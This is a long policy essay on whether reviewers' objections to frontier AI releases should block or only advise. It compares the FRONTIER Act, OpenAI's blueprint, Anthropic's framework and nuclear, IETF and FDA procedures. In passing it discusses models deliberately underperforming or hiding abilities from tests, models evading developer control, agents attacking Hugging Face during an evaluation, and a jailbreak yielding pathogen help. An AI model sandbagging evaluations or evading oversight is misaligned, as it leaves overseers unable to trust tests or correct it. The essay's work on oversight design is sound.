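Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar effect in drug regulation. A regulator with a veto usually demands more proof than a firm would want for itself, so firms run more tests. Firms also return to the same regulator with new products, and a good reputation can make later approvals faster and more likely. AI developers, who release several models a year, would have the same reason to behave well. Amodei seems to have a similar incentive in mind. Johnson reports that Amodei considered slowing AI development either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking new models until their safeguards caught up. He was more "enthusiastic" about blocking because it gives companies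 an incentive to build safer technology.

The analogy with contracts has an important limit, because the miller could avoid the penalty by saying one sentence, whereas a developer may not have the evidence needed to end a hold. DeepMind could easily have defined severe harm, but it may have had no answer to the objection that behavioural tests alone were not enough. A hold over that objection might encourage the industry to fund better methods, but in the meantime it would only delay the model.

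Blocking release also gives the company an incentive to offer whatever evidence will satisfy the reviewer, which may not be the most honest evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Reviewers therefore need enough access to check the company's answers, which blocking release does not give them.

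### Developers can outlast an advisory objection

1. An advisory objection affects a release only if a regulator acts on it.
2. Regulators are often slow, and releasing early is worth a lot to a developer.
3. Once many people rely on a model, restricting it becomes more costly, so regulators grow more reluctant.
4. So developers will often release models over sound objections and keep them on the market.

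The second premise has good support. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) confirms that the delay was to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January, according to WPXI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a regulator took three months to rule, the developer might already have moved on to another model.

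Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The pressure he has in mind is the kind that led OpenAI executives to set aside their employees' warnings to meet release deadlines.

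But companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the essay announcing the delay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in several software companies fell that day. Fable 5 is a counterexample to the third premise, since the government restricted it despite its large number of users.

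A bigger problem is that the blocking default moves the pressure onto the reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay the IVOs that assess them, and Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps. A reviewer whose objection would cost a client millions may decide not to write it down, while one who can't block a release is freer to be frank. So the argument from commercial pressure works only if reviewers don't depend on developers for their income. A faster, better-funded regulator would also remove much of the problem without changing the default.

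### Whether approval regulation fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell offer the most developed criticism of giving regulators a veto over frontier models. They argue that drug approval works because of conditions that AI may not meet. A drug is an identifiable molecule, but users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one. Drug regulators also know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and large trials show how often they occur. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and some may be of kinds that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

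Regulators also need to see what firms are doing. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but nothing similar exists for AI developers, who share little and document their tests inconsistently. Oversight is patchy even in medicine. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

Supporters of blocking by default can reply that a hold over a specific objection requires much less than full drug-style approval. Reviewers don't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to notice that a key term has no definition or that the developer has withheld its test records. This reply is right for objections about logic, missing evidence and access. It is less convincing for an objection such as the claim that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, because nobody has agreed on what evidence would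 settle it, and a hold could last until one side gave up.

Supporters of blocking can also answer the objection that AI development is hard to see. The leading developers are few and well known, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the companies supplying computing power could detect large training runs. They add that regulation creates some of the visibility it needs, since drug companies register their molecules because the law requires it. Embedded evaluators have limited access, but they now see more of OpenAI and Anthropic than outsiders did in 2024. This reply works for the big American companies today, but it would fail if smaller firms learned to build frontier models cheaply or if development moved to countries with weaker rules.

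Carpenter and Ezell say they are not presenting an impossibility result. They note that American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect and remove products already on sale, and that review before sale came only in the 1930s. A supporter of the advisory default could take this as a reason to let regulators learn before giving them a veto. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that learning by experience is dangerous when the worst harms may be hard to recover from. Their criticism seriously weakens the case for blocking by default when nobody yet knows how to answer an objection, but the case still holds when the developer can answer it.

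### Models in use inside the company

Critics also point out that a hold on public release still lets the developer's staff use the model, including to help build the next one. Thieves can also take the weights before any release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a hold on public release would not have prevented it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a drug kept off the market poses little danger, but others might steal or copy an unreleased model, so they ask whether large training runs should need approval as well.

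A hold could even make this worse, because while it lasts only the developer can use the model for research, and outsiders have less chance to discover its faults.

The natural reply is to extend the hold to internal use, as Amodei proposes. Under his plan, developers would have to assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, and authorities could stop either. He also wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days so that human researchers have time to study a new model before it contributes to its successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. During that time, staff can still use models that the company considers safe to use internally for security and safety research.

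Those who give this reply concede that a hold on public release covers only some of the risk. It protects against misuse by the public, since someone with a free account cannot get help with an attack from an unreleased model, but it does almost nothing about a model that acts against its developer's wishes inside the company.

Extending the hold also makes it harder to enforce. An outside reviewer would have to see how staff use the model and distinguish safety research from capabilities research, though both may involve the same people and experiments. OpenAI's procedure for training runs shows that a company can give some of its own managers the power to stop internal work, but no developer has given that power to an outsider.

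## The case for release unless a regulator upholds the objection

Supporters of the advisory default usually want outsiders to test frontier models, and many want the law to require it. But they think reviewers should investigate and warn, and a public official should decide whether a warning is serious enough to stop a release. Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 take this approach, though only one gives the official power to act.

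### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

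Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would still be liable for severe harms, and federal agencies could not use the model until it had a recognised safety evaluation.

Suppose CAISI suspected, as DeepMind's reviewers did, that a model might be underperforming on purpose. The release would go ahead whether or not CAISI reported this by the deadline. The public would learn of the suspicion if CAISI reported it in time, but might learn nothing if CAISI was still investigating.

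The blueprint is weaker than the advisory default, under which some authority can uphold an objection. It is also convenient for OpenAI. Anthropic sells similar products, but eight days later it proposed that the government be able to block or reverse releases that fail its tests. Khan's (2026) commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls Anthropic's proposal a sharply different answer to the same question.

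### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power that OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger developers would have more duties, and a developer would have to retain an IVO only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

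The IVO would report any deficiency to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it is making the recommended fixes, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy and send the Under Secretary a summary including the IVO's judgement. The developer could keep releasing models throughout. It would risk penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file its reply, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap.

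The 72-hour referral to the Secretary is for more serious cases, but its trigger is lower than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

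- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The risk therefore has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. An IVO could presumably refer a model that readily gave out unpublished help with a pathogen, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

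Only the Secretary could then restrict the model. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users and uses, and it could apply to training and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

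Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a related design, in which the government would go to court to halt a system if other protections failed.

The bill's future has been unclear since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance it without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not signed on to the changes. According to her summary of 19 November, the new version would let stronger state laws survive. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is unclear whether she would change the referral duty or the Secretary's power.

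Obernolte hopes to pass a bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, when any unpassed bill will lapse. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would fund CAISI at $100 million a year, but that provision comes from the pair's June draft, the Great American AI Act, and is missing from the July bill.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a company reported a serious incident. Reviewers' objections would again be advisory by default, and they would not trigger such an order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

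### Young science makes objections hard to settle

Reviewers disagree about how to measure some of the dangers that worry them most. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI systems are speeding up their own development. Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled.

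Supporters of the advisory default see this as a reason not to let an objection by itself block a release. Two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it might evade control, so under a blocking rule the release would depend on which team happened to review it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it wise to keep detailed technical standards out of the law, since today's standards may soon be misleading or irrelevant.

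However, immature science also weakens the developer's claim that the model is safe. It makes an objection harder to uphold too, because the Secretary would have to give a factual basis for a final order. Without an accepted test, the Secretary would struggle to provide that basis, and a model could stay on the market because the science was too immature to show it was unsafe.

So the argument counts against blocking a release indefinitely over a question nobody can yet answer, but not against blocking one over an undefined term or withheld test records.

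### Someone should answer for stopping a release

Stopping a release can cost a company a great deal and deprive the public of something useful, so supporters of the advisory default want a named official to take responsibility for the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days, publish final orders with reasons, and defend them in court. An IVO is a private body chosen by its client. If its objection alone could stop a release, the IVO would exercise a public power without any of these duties.

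The June order against Anthropic's models shows why procedure matters. The Institute for Law & AI argues that, even if the order was justified, the government gave the company no due process and improvised with powers that were not meant for frontier AI and may have been legally questionable. The institute wants legislation to fix this. The FRONTIER Act would do so by making the Secretary's emergency power the only federal route for restricting a model on these grounds.

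The James Madison Institute goes further and opposes coercive power altogether, because the government could hold models "hostage for political concessions." It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI before release. But without coercive power, no regulator could uphold an objection, and the outcome would depend on the developer's goodwill.

The accountability argument is strong against a veto that nobody can override but much weaker against a hold that the Secretary could lift, because a named official would answer for the outcome under that rule too.

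Supporters of the Act should also worry that the Secretary must give reasons for restricting a model but not for ignoring a referral. The required reports to Congress cover orders, hearings and court cases, but not referrals that led to nothing. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals, which would make it harder to hide one, but a Secretary could still help a company by ignoring a referral without explanation.

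This worry is realistic. Lau and colleagues report that in November, House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. The inquiry may find nothing, but it concerns the office that would receive the IVOs' warnings. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring that office to answer each referral in writing within a fixed time, and the release could go ahead in the meantime.

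### Reviewers may be franker when an objection is advisory

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a strong reason to write down their doubts. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame.

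Under the advisory default, an IVO can protect itself in this way with little harm to its client. If every reported fault stopped a release, the IVO would have to choose between protecting its licence and keeping a client who could hire another verifier. King expects competition to improve IVOs because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, but some developers might also avoid one known for being strict.

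The threat of losing a licence could also lead an IVO to report every minor doubt. Such reports would do little harm if they were advisory, but could cause long, pointless delays if they blocked release. The bill limits this somewhat, since a vague complaint without an adequate fix wouldn't save the IVO's licence.

All of this is a prediction from incentives, because no IVO exists yet. It also assumes that someone acts on frank objections. If developers routinely ignored them and the Secretary never stepped in, reviewers might stop putting much effort into them.

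### Delay has costs, and they may fall on the wrong developers

Holding back a model keeps it from everyone it would have helped. The FRONTIER Act accounts for this by treating protection as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An objection to a gap in a safety case doesn't address the benefits, so it can't show by itself that the model fails this test. But nobody can weigh the benefits against the risk without some estimate of the risk, and DeepMind's reviewers complained that the company had not given one.

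A blocking rule would also bind only the developers that have to undergo review. King points out that the FRONTIER Act would miss a research company that had spent well over $10 billion but had no revenue, because a developer needs an IVO only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. If an IVO's objection blocked release, OpenAI could have to wait while a company with no IVO released a similar model. King would require an IVO for any developer that meets either test. That would help with American companies, but a hold would still be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that posts its model's weights online.

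Even among companies under review, a blocking rule might penalise the more open ones. DeepMind's reviewers could list twenty defeaters partly because DeepMind had set out its argument explicitly. A developer that feared a hold might write a vaguer safety case, with fewer steps to challenge. Reviewers could reject vague cases, but they would need a minimum standard that applied to every developer.

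These drawbacks are real, but how serious they are depends on the length of the hold. Rivals would gain little from a two-week wait for a missing definition but could gain a lot from an open-ended wait for better science.

### The evaluator may run out of time

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that its evaluation requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI is too busy to finish an evaluation, the model is released anyway. She also points out that liability after a catastrophe does not undo the damage.

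Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need evaluation, and CAISI can finish only twelve of the evaluations on time. The other eight models, or 40 per cent, would be released without a completed evaluation. A developer that expected a bad result might choose to release its model in a busy month.

OpenAI has a partial answer, because its blueprint would make evaluation mandatory only after CAISI had built up its capacity. It also asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. But CAISI could later lose staff or funding, and the deadline would still apply.

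More funding would help. The June draft included $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, the minimum Sexton proposed. Khan thinks that even with this much, CAISI would struggle to match AI companies' salaries for experts and to set up classified computing, though the tests themselves would cost fairly little to run. The July bill leaves CAISI out and authorises no budget for the new Under Secretary's office. King supports the bill but wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply trusted testing methods while other officials do the regulating.

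The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem because developers would pay for their own IVOs, so the number of reviewers could grow with the industry. But a referral would still need the Secretary's attention, and a small, overworked staff could leave a sound objection unanswered for weeks.

Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This short hold would partly accept the blocking default. It seems a good compromise because a busy regulator would get more time but could not delay a model forever. The regulator would still need enough staff to use the extra time.

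### Nobody has to decide before release

Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. That complaint would still apply if CAISI had all the staff it needed. The IVO's regular reports come every six months and mainly cover the developer's safety practices. A developer could release a new model the day after a report, and the next regular report might not come for almost six months.

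Supporters can reply that the bill lets officials act earlier than a check on public release would. The IVO would have continuing access to the company's records and staff, and would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could demand a new assessment at any time, and the Secretary could restrict a model before release, including during training or while only staff were using it.

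These replies show that somebody could examine a model before release, but nobody would have to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues more broadly that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, although all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this criticism, since an IVO would judge whether the practices were adequate. But the developer could publish an unfavourable judgement and carry on, unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk or the Under Secretary's rules required a fix.

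Congress could combine the two designs. CAISI or an IVO would have to evaluate each major model before release, as OpenAI proposes for CAISI, and the Secretary could then block the release, as in the FRONTIER Act. This would be a much stronger advisory default than either proposal. It would meet most of Sexton's complaint, although the release would still go ahead if the Secretary did not decide.

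## Which objections should have the power to stop a release

DeepMind's reviewers raised some objections that the company could easily have met and others that it may have had no way to answer. Blocking releases over every unresolved objection would hold models back over questions nobody can settle, while treating every objection as advisory would let developers ignore faults they could easily fix. On the middle view, some objections block a release and the rest are advisory.

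The hard part is deciding which objections can block a release, and someone has to set the criteria before the objections arrive. A developer that judged objections as they came in would find few worth stopping for, and a reviewer who judged them would in effect hold a general veto. Anthropic has suggested criteria for AI, and nuclear regulators, internet engineers and drug regulators already use their own.

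### Anthropic's four violations

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting these criteria. Each covered company would regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see its unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish any disagreement with its claims.

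On blocking unsafe models, Anthropic offers policymakers a range of options and says they could start with a lighter version. In one of them, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
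4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The catastrophic harm must come from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, or the automation of AI research. The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could also seek limits on models already in use.

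Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for any remedy. Another option, which it calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the four violations and never on its own assessment of risk.

Three of the violations concern the quality of the review, not how dangerous the model is. An evaluator could therefore trigger enforcement if the company refused to provide records, without showing that the model would hurt anyone. But an evaluator who found a gap in the safety case could trigger enforcement only after concluding that the model posed a significant risk. DeepMind's reviewers found gaps but had not reached that conclusion, so under Anthropic's list their objections would have remained advice.

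Cabined discretion would make it hard for a government to use safety as a pretext. An agency bound by it could not have issued an order like the one against Fable 5 in June unless an evaluator, or Anthropic itself, had already found a significant risk. But it would also bind an agency that knew more than the evaluator, perhaps from intelligence about a planned attack. And because it makes the evaluator's judgement decisive, it depends more than the other options on having good evaluators, yet as Anthropic admits, no mature system of independent evaluation exists.

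Timing is another weakness. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban covers further models, so an evaluator's finding would usually stop the developer's next release rather than the model evaluated. To hold back the evaluated model, a law would have to require the evaluation before release.

### How nuclear regulators sort their concerns

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses reactor designs before anyone builds them, on an indicative timetable of four years. Its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) sorts the concerns that arise into three grades. A Regulatory Query asks for clarification and does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A Regulatory Observation identifies a potential shortfall that will take new work to fix. A Regulatory Issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR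 from accepting the design. ONR can upgrade a query to an observation or an issue if the company does not answer it properly, and it can also go straight to the higher grades.

A company that receives an observation or an issue must submit a plan setting out the work it will do and how long that will take. In September 2020, for example, ONR raised an observation about spent-fuel storage for a proposed reactor, the UK HPR1000. ONR's *Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020) gave the company three weeks to acknowledge it and just over five to agree a plan.

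If significant but fixable concerns remain at the end of the assessment, and the company has credible plans for fixing them, ONR can issue an interim acceptance that lists them. The company can carry on with other work, but ONR will not consider permitting safety-related construction until the concerns are resolved. If a shortfall is unacceptable, ONR withholds acceptance. It leaves lesser matters, such as those that depend on the site, for the future operator to settle.

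AI reviewers could likewise tie each objection to the step it should stop. An objection about misuse by the public might block a model's general release but allow internal use, and an objection that users could remove the safeguards might block only the release of its weights.

The rest of ONR's process is harder to copy. ONR both raises the concerns and judges the answers, so it never faces a reviewer it cannot overrule. Its acceptance of a design is also not legally binding, since a company may apply for a site licence without it. The legal barrier is the separate permission to build, which has no equivalent for frontier AI.

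### How internet engineers limit a veto

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. A committee of area directors, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), reviews each proposed standard before publication. Any director can enter a "Discuss", which blocks the document until that director is satisfied. This is close to a reviewer's veto, and the IETF has had to find ways to manage it.

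One answer was to limit the grounds for a veto. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the committee's criteria, which the IESG dates to 2014 and still lists as active. A director may block a standard because it would create serious security holes, because its text is too vague for separate products built on it to work together, or because its authors skipped a required step. A director may not block it over style, over a preference between technically sound approaches, or by pasting in an outsider's review that the director cannot defend. A director also may not raise new complaints about unchanged text that he or she has already reviewed, or file what the criteria call an "IOU", which claims that something is wrong and promises details later.

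The other answer was a way to overrule a lone objector. Under the ballot rules published by the IESG (2025), if a document comes back to a second meeting with still only one Discuss, and no other director has recorded support for that objection, the committee approves the document. If a deadlock remains, the chair can require every director to read the document and vote. Approval then requires two-thirds voting Yes and no more than two voting No.

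When nine or more directors vote, the limit on No votes is stricter than the two-thirds requirement. With 13 voting, two-thirds is nine, but at most two can vote No, so at least 11 must vote Yes. One director can therefore delay a document until the second meeting, two can delay it until the chair calls a vote, and three can send it back to its authors.

### How drug regulators stop a trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to an FDA procedure for biological products, the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial.

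*Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), section 21 CFR 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the only grounds on which the US Food and Drug Administration may put a drug trial on hold. For an early trial, the main grounds are an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading or incomplete brochure for those investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. The agency may also hold a later trial if its design is clearly inadequate to meet its objectives. Under the preceding section of the code, the agency's other comments are "solely advisory".

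Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the company before imposing a hold. According to FDA guidance, discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over poor monitoring of patients. If discussion fails, the agency can impose the hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or give reasons for keeping it. Even if the agency misses that deadline, the trial cannot start until the agency says it can, whereas before a hold the company can go ahead if the agency says nothing.

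FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of an objection to a trial that would dose every participant at once, although the product might cause an unpredictable acute reaction. The objection is specific enough that the remedy, staggering the doses, is obvious.

An FDA staff reviewer cannot impose a hold alone. FDA policy reserves that power for division directors and forbids them to delegate it. The reviewer therefore only advises, but the grounds for a hold are few and a named official is close at hand to decide. The IETF lets reviewers veto, but their colleagues can override them. The middle view could use either approach for AI, but the FDA's depends on an official who will act within days.

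### Tests for the line

Severity works better as a minimum requirement for blocking a release than as the only test. A minimum would keep trivial faults from delaying a release, but safety cases for frontier models are mostly about catastrophes, so almost any serious objection to one would pass. A severity test also rewards exaggeration, because a far-fetched objection passes as easily as a sound one if the imagined harm is large enough. The FRONTIER Act's figures for deaths, injuries and damage would serve as the minimum.

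A list of risk types is easier to apply, and reviewers can use Anthropic's four categories to decide where to look. The list should also cover objections to the evidence about those risks. For example, a model that underperformed on purpose could make the tests for all four unreliable.

Some risks are also easier to measure than others. Testers can count how often a model gives forbidden help with a pathogen, but they have no accepted measure of loss of control. If an objection could block a release only when it concerned a listed risk and rested on a repeatable test, objections about loss of control would almost never block one, even though that harm might be among the hardest to reverse.

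An objection should be specific, because nobody can resolve it without knowing what it asks for. The IETF tells its directors that their reasons for objecting must be clear and actionable, and advises them to suggest a fix. Reproducibility is a narrower requirement, under which a second team following the written description should get the same result. Because models answer differently from one attempt to the next, that team should look for a similar failure rate, not an identical reply. It is better to require that someone other than the objector can check the claim, since some good objections can't be reproduced. For example, anyone reading a safety case can see that a definition is missing, but there is no result to reproduce.

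An objection that the reviewer was denied time or access has the strongest case for blocking a release. The facts are usually on record, the developer can fix the problem itself, and a reviewer who sees nothing cannot find anything else to object to. Anthropic's third violation covers this objection, and the FDA's ground of insufficient information is similar.

Reviewers can always ask for more information. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) deals with this by spending the first year agreeing the scope of its assessment and a schedule of documents. An AI developer and its reviewer could agree a much shorter list, and only a failure to supply something on it would block release. A reviewer who ran out of time because they took on too much work could not block release for that reason.

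None of the three bodies lets outsiders block, but all of them can use what outsiders know. An IETF director may rely on an outside review after checking it and agreeing with it. ONR considers public comments and contractors' work but makes every decision itself. For AI, an academic, a rival or a worried employee could take evidence to a qualified reviewer, who would check it and sign the objection. Amazon could have raised its concerns about Fable 5 this way before they reached the White House. The process fails if reviewers are too timid or too dependent to sign, so they need the protections from retaliation that evaluators demanded in their open letter.

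The number of reviewers who share an objection is the least useful test of whether it should start a block. There are few AI evaluators, and they see different evidence. Apollo will have access to OpenAI training records that other evaluators may lack, so it could be the only one with grounds to object. Requiring a second reviewer to agree would then keep its objection from starting a block. But the more reviewers who can each stop a release, the more often a mistaken one will. The IETF has a sensible solution, in which one objector can start a block but needs support from others to keep it in place.

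The tests together suggest that an objection should block release if a qualified reviewer signs it and specifies what would resolve it, it bears on a listed catastrophic risk, and someone else can check it. Refusing reviewers the access they were promised should block release by itself. Every other objection should be advisory, but the developer should have to publish it with a reply.

### A procedure for clearing a blocking objection

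A line between blocking and advisory objections is little use if nobody can end a block. The three systems suggest a procedure, with periods shortened to suit AI:

1. **Written grounds.** The reviewer signs an objection that names the step of the safety case at fault and the ground for blocking, and attaches the evidence. The hold starts then.
2. **Conditions for clearance.** The same document states what the developer must do or show to end the hold.
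3. **Deadline.** Once the developer has replied to every point, the reviewer has a week to clear the objection or explain why the reply falls short. The reviewer may raise new points only about what the developer has changed.
4. **Escalation.** If they still disagree, or the reviewer misses the deadline, a second reviewer with the same access has two weeks to give a written opinion. The dispute then goes to a named official.
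5. **Reasoned override.** The official has a week to uphold the objection or override it, and must publish reasons either way.

The limit on new points follows IETF practice. The FDA, by contrast, can continue a hold because of new deficiencies in the company's response. That is reasonable when the response contains new data, but without a limit a reviewer could keep a model off the market by repeatedly finding new faults.

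The rules must also cover what happens if the official does nothing. Under the FDA's rule the hold would continue, and an overworked office could delay a model indefinitely. If the hold ended instead, the developer would benefit from the office's backlog. A compromise is to extend the hold once, by a week, and then end it unless the developer is still withholding agreed access or the second reviewer has confirmed the fault. In either case, the developer can end the hold by resolving the objection, and the second reviewer can confirm that it has done so.

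A developer that replied at once and disputed every point would wait at most five weeks for a ruling. That is long enough to hurt the developer, since Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial. Most disputes should end sooner. The FDA's experience with discussion is encouraging, though drug companies have had decades to learn what the agency expects.

The official who can override a blocking objection should not be responsible for the company's revenue. If OpenAI's leadership could override one, for example, the objection would in effect be advisory. One candidate is the Under Secretary whom the FRONTIER Act would create.

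### Three invented objections

The tests sort three made-up objections as follows.

| Test | Bypass of biological safeguards | Reviewer refused access | Dispute over a theoretical argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm is catastrophic | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Type of risk is on the list | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Someone else can check it | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes, from the records | Only that the disagreement exists |
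| A qualified reviewer signs it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another reviewer agrees | Yes | Not needed | Some do |
| Effect on release | Blocks | Blocks | Advises |

Suppose a reviewer finds a way of wording requests that makes a model give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen in 40 of 50 attempts. A second team, working from the reviewer's description, succeeds in 36 of 50. The objection blocks the release. The developer adds a filter, and the reviewer and the second team repeat the test.

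The clearance condition should state the number of attempts and include variations on the wording, since a filter may catch one phrase and miss another. If 50 new attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level), and a patient attacker would keep asking. Lowering that figure to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

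The developer might also argue that rival models already give the same help. Anthropic made a similar argument about the jailbreak of Fable 5. This argument does not contradict the reviewer's finding, so the official would judge it and could override the objection if the claim is true. The official might also let the developer release a version that refuses all questions on the subject while the hold on the full model continues. FDA holds can also be partial, covering one trial in an application but not the others.

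Suppose a developer agreed to show its reviewer the records of the model's final training run, then refused for security reasons. The reviewer objects without claiming that the model is dangerous. To clear the objection, the developer must produce the records, perhaps in a locked room on its own premises, and make up the lost review time. If the reviewer lost ten days, the release stays on hold until the reviewer has had those ten days.

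If the dispute reaches the official, the official decides only whether the records were on the agreed list and whether a substitute would do as well. If the reviewer had demanded every employee's private messages, the complaint would have been advisory, because those messages were not on the list. Some developers may prefer a long hold to handing over damaging records, and they are free to choose that, but the model stays unreleased.

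In the third case, the reviewer argues that a model clever enough to recognise a test could hide its abilities, so passing the tests proves little. The developer has run several tests designed to catch this and found no sign of it. The two agree on the facts but disagree on how much weight the argument deserves. No result they could feasibly obtain would resolve the disagreement, so the objection is advisory and does not block the release. It is published with the developer's reply.

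The reviewer can still turn an advisory objection into a blocking one in one way, by showing that a specific, obtainable piece of evidence is missing. For example, the developer might be able to train a copy of the model on the test tasks, to see whether its score jumps in a way that suggests hidden ability, but not have done so. Once the developer supplies the evidence, the objection becomes advisory again, even if the reviewer remains unconvinced.

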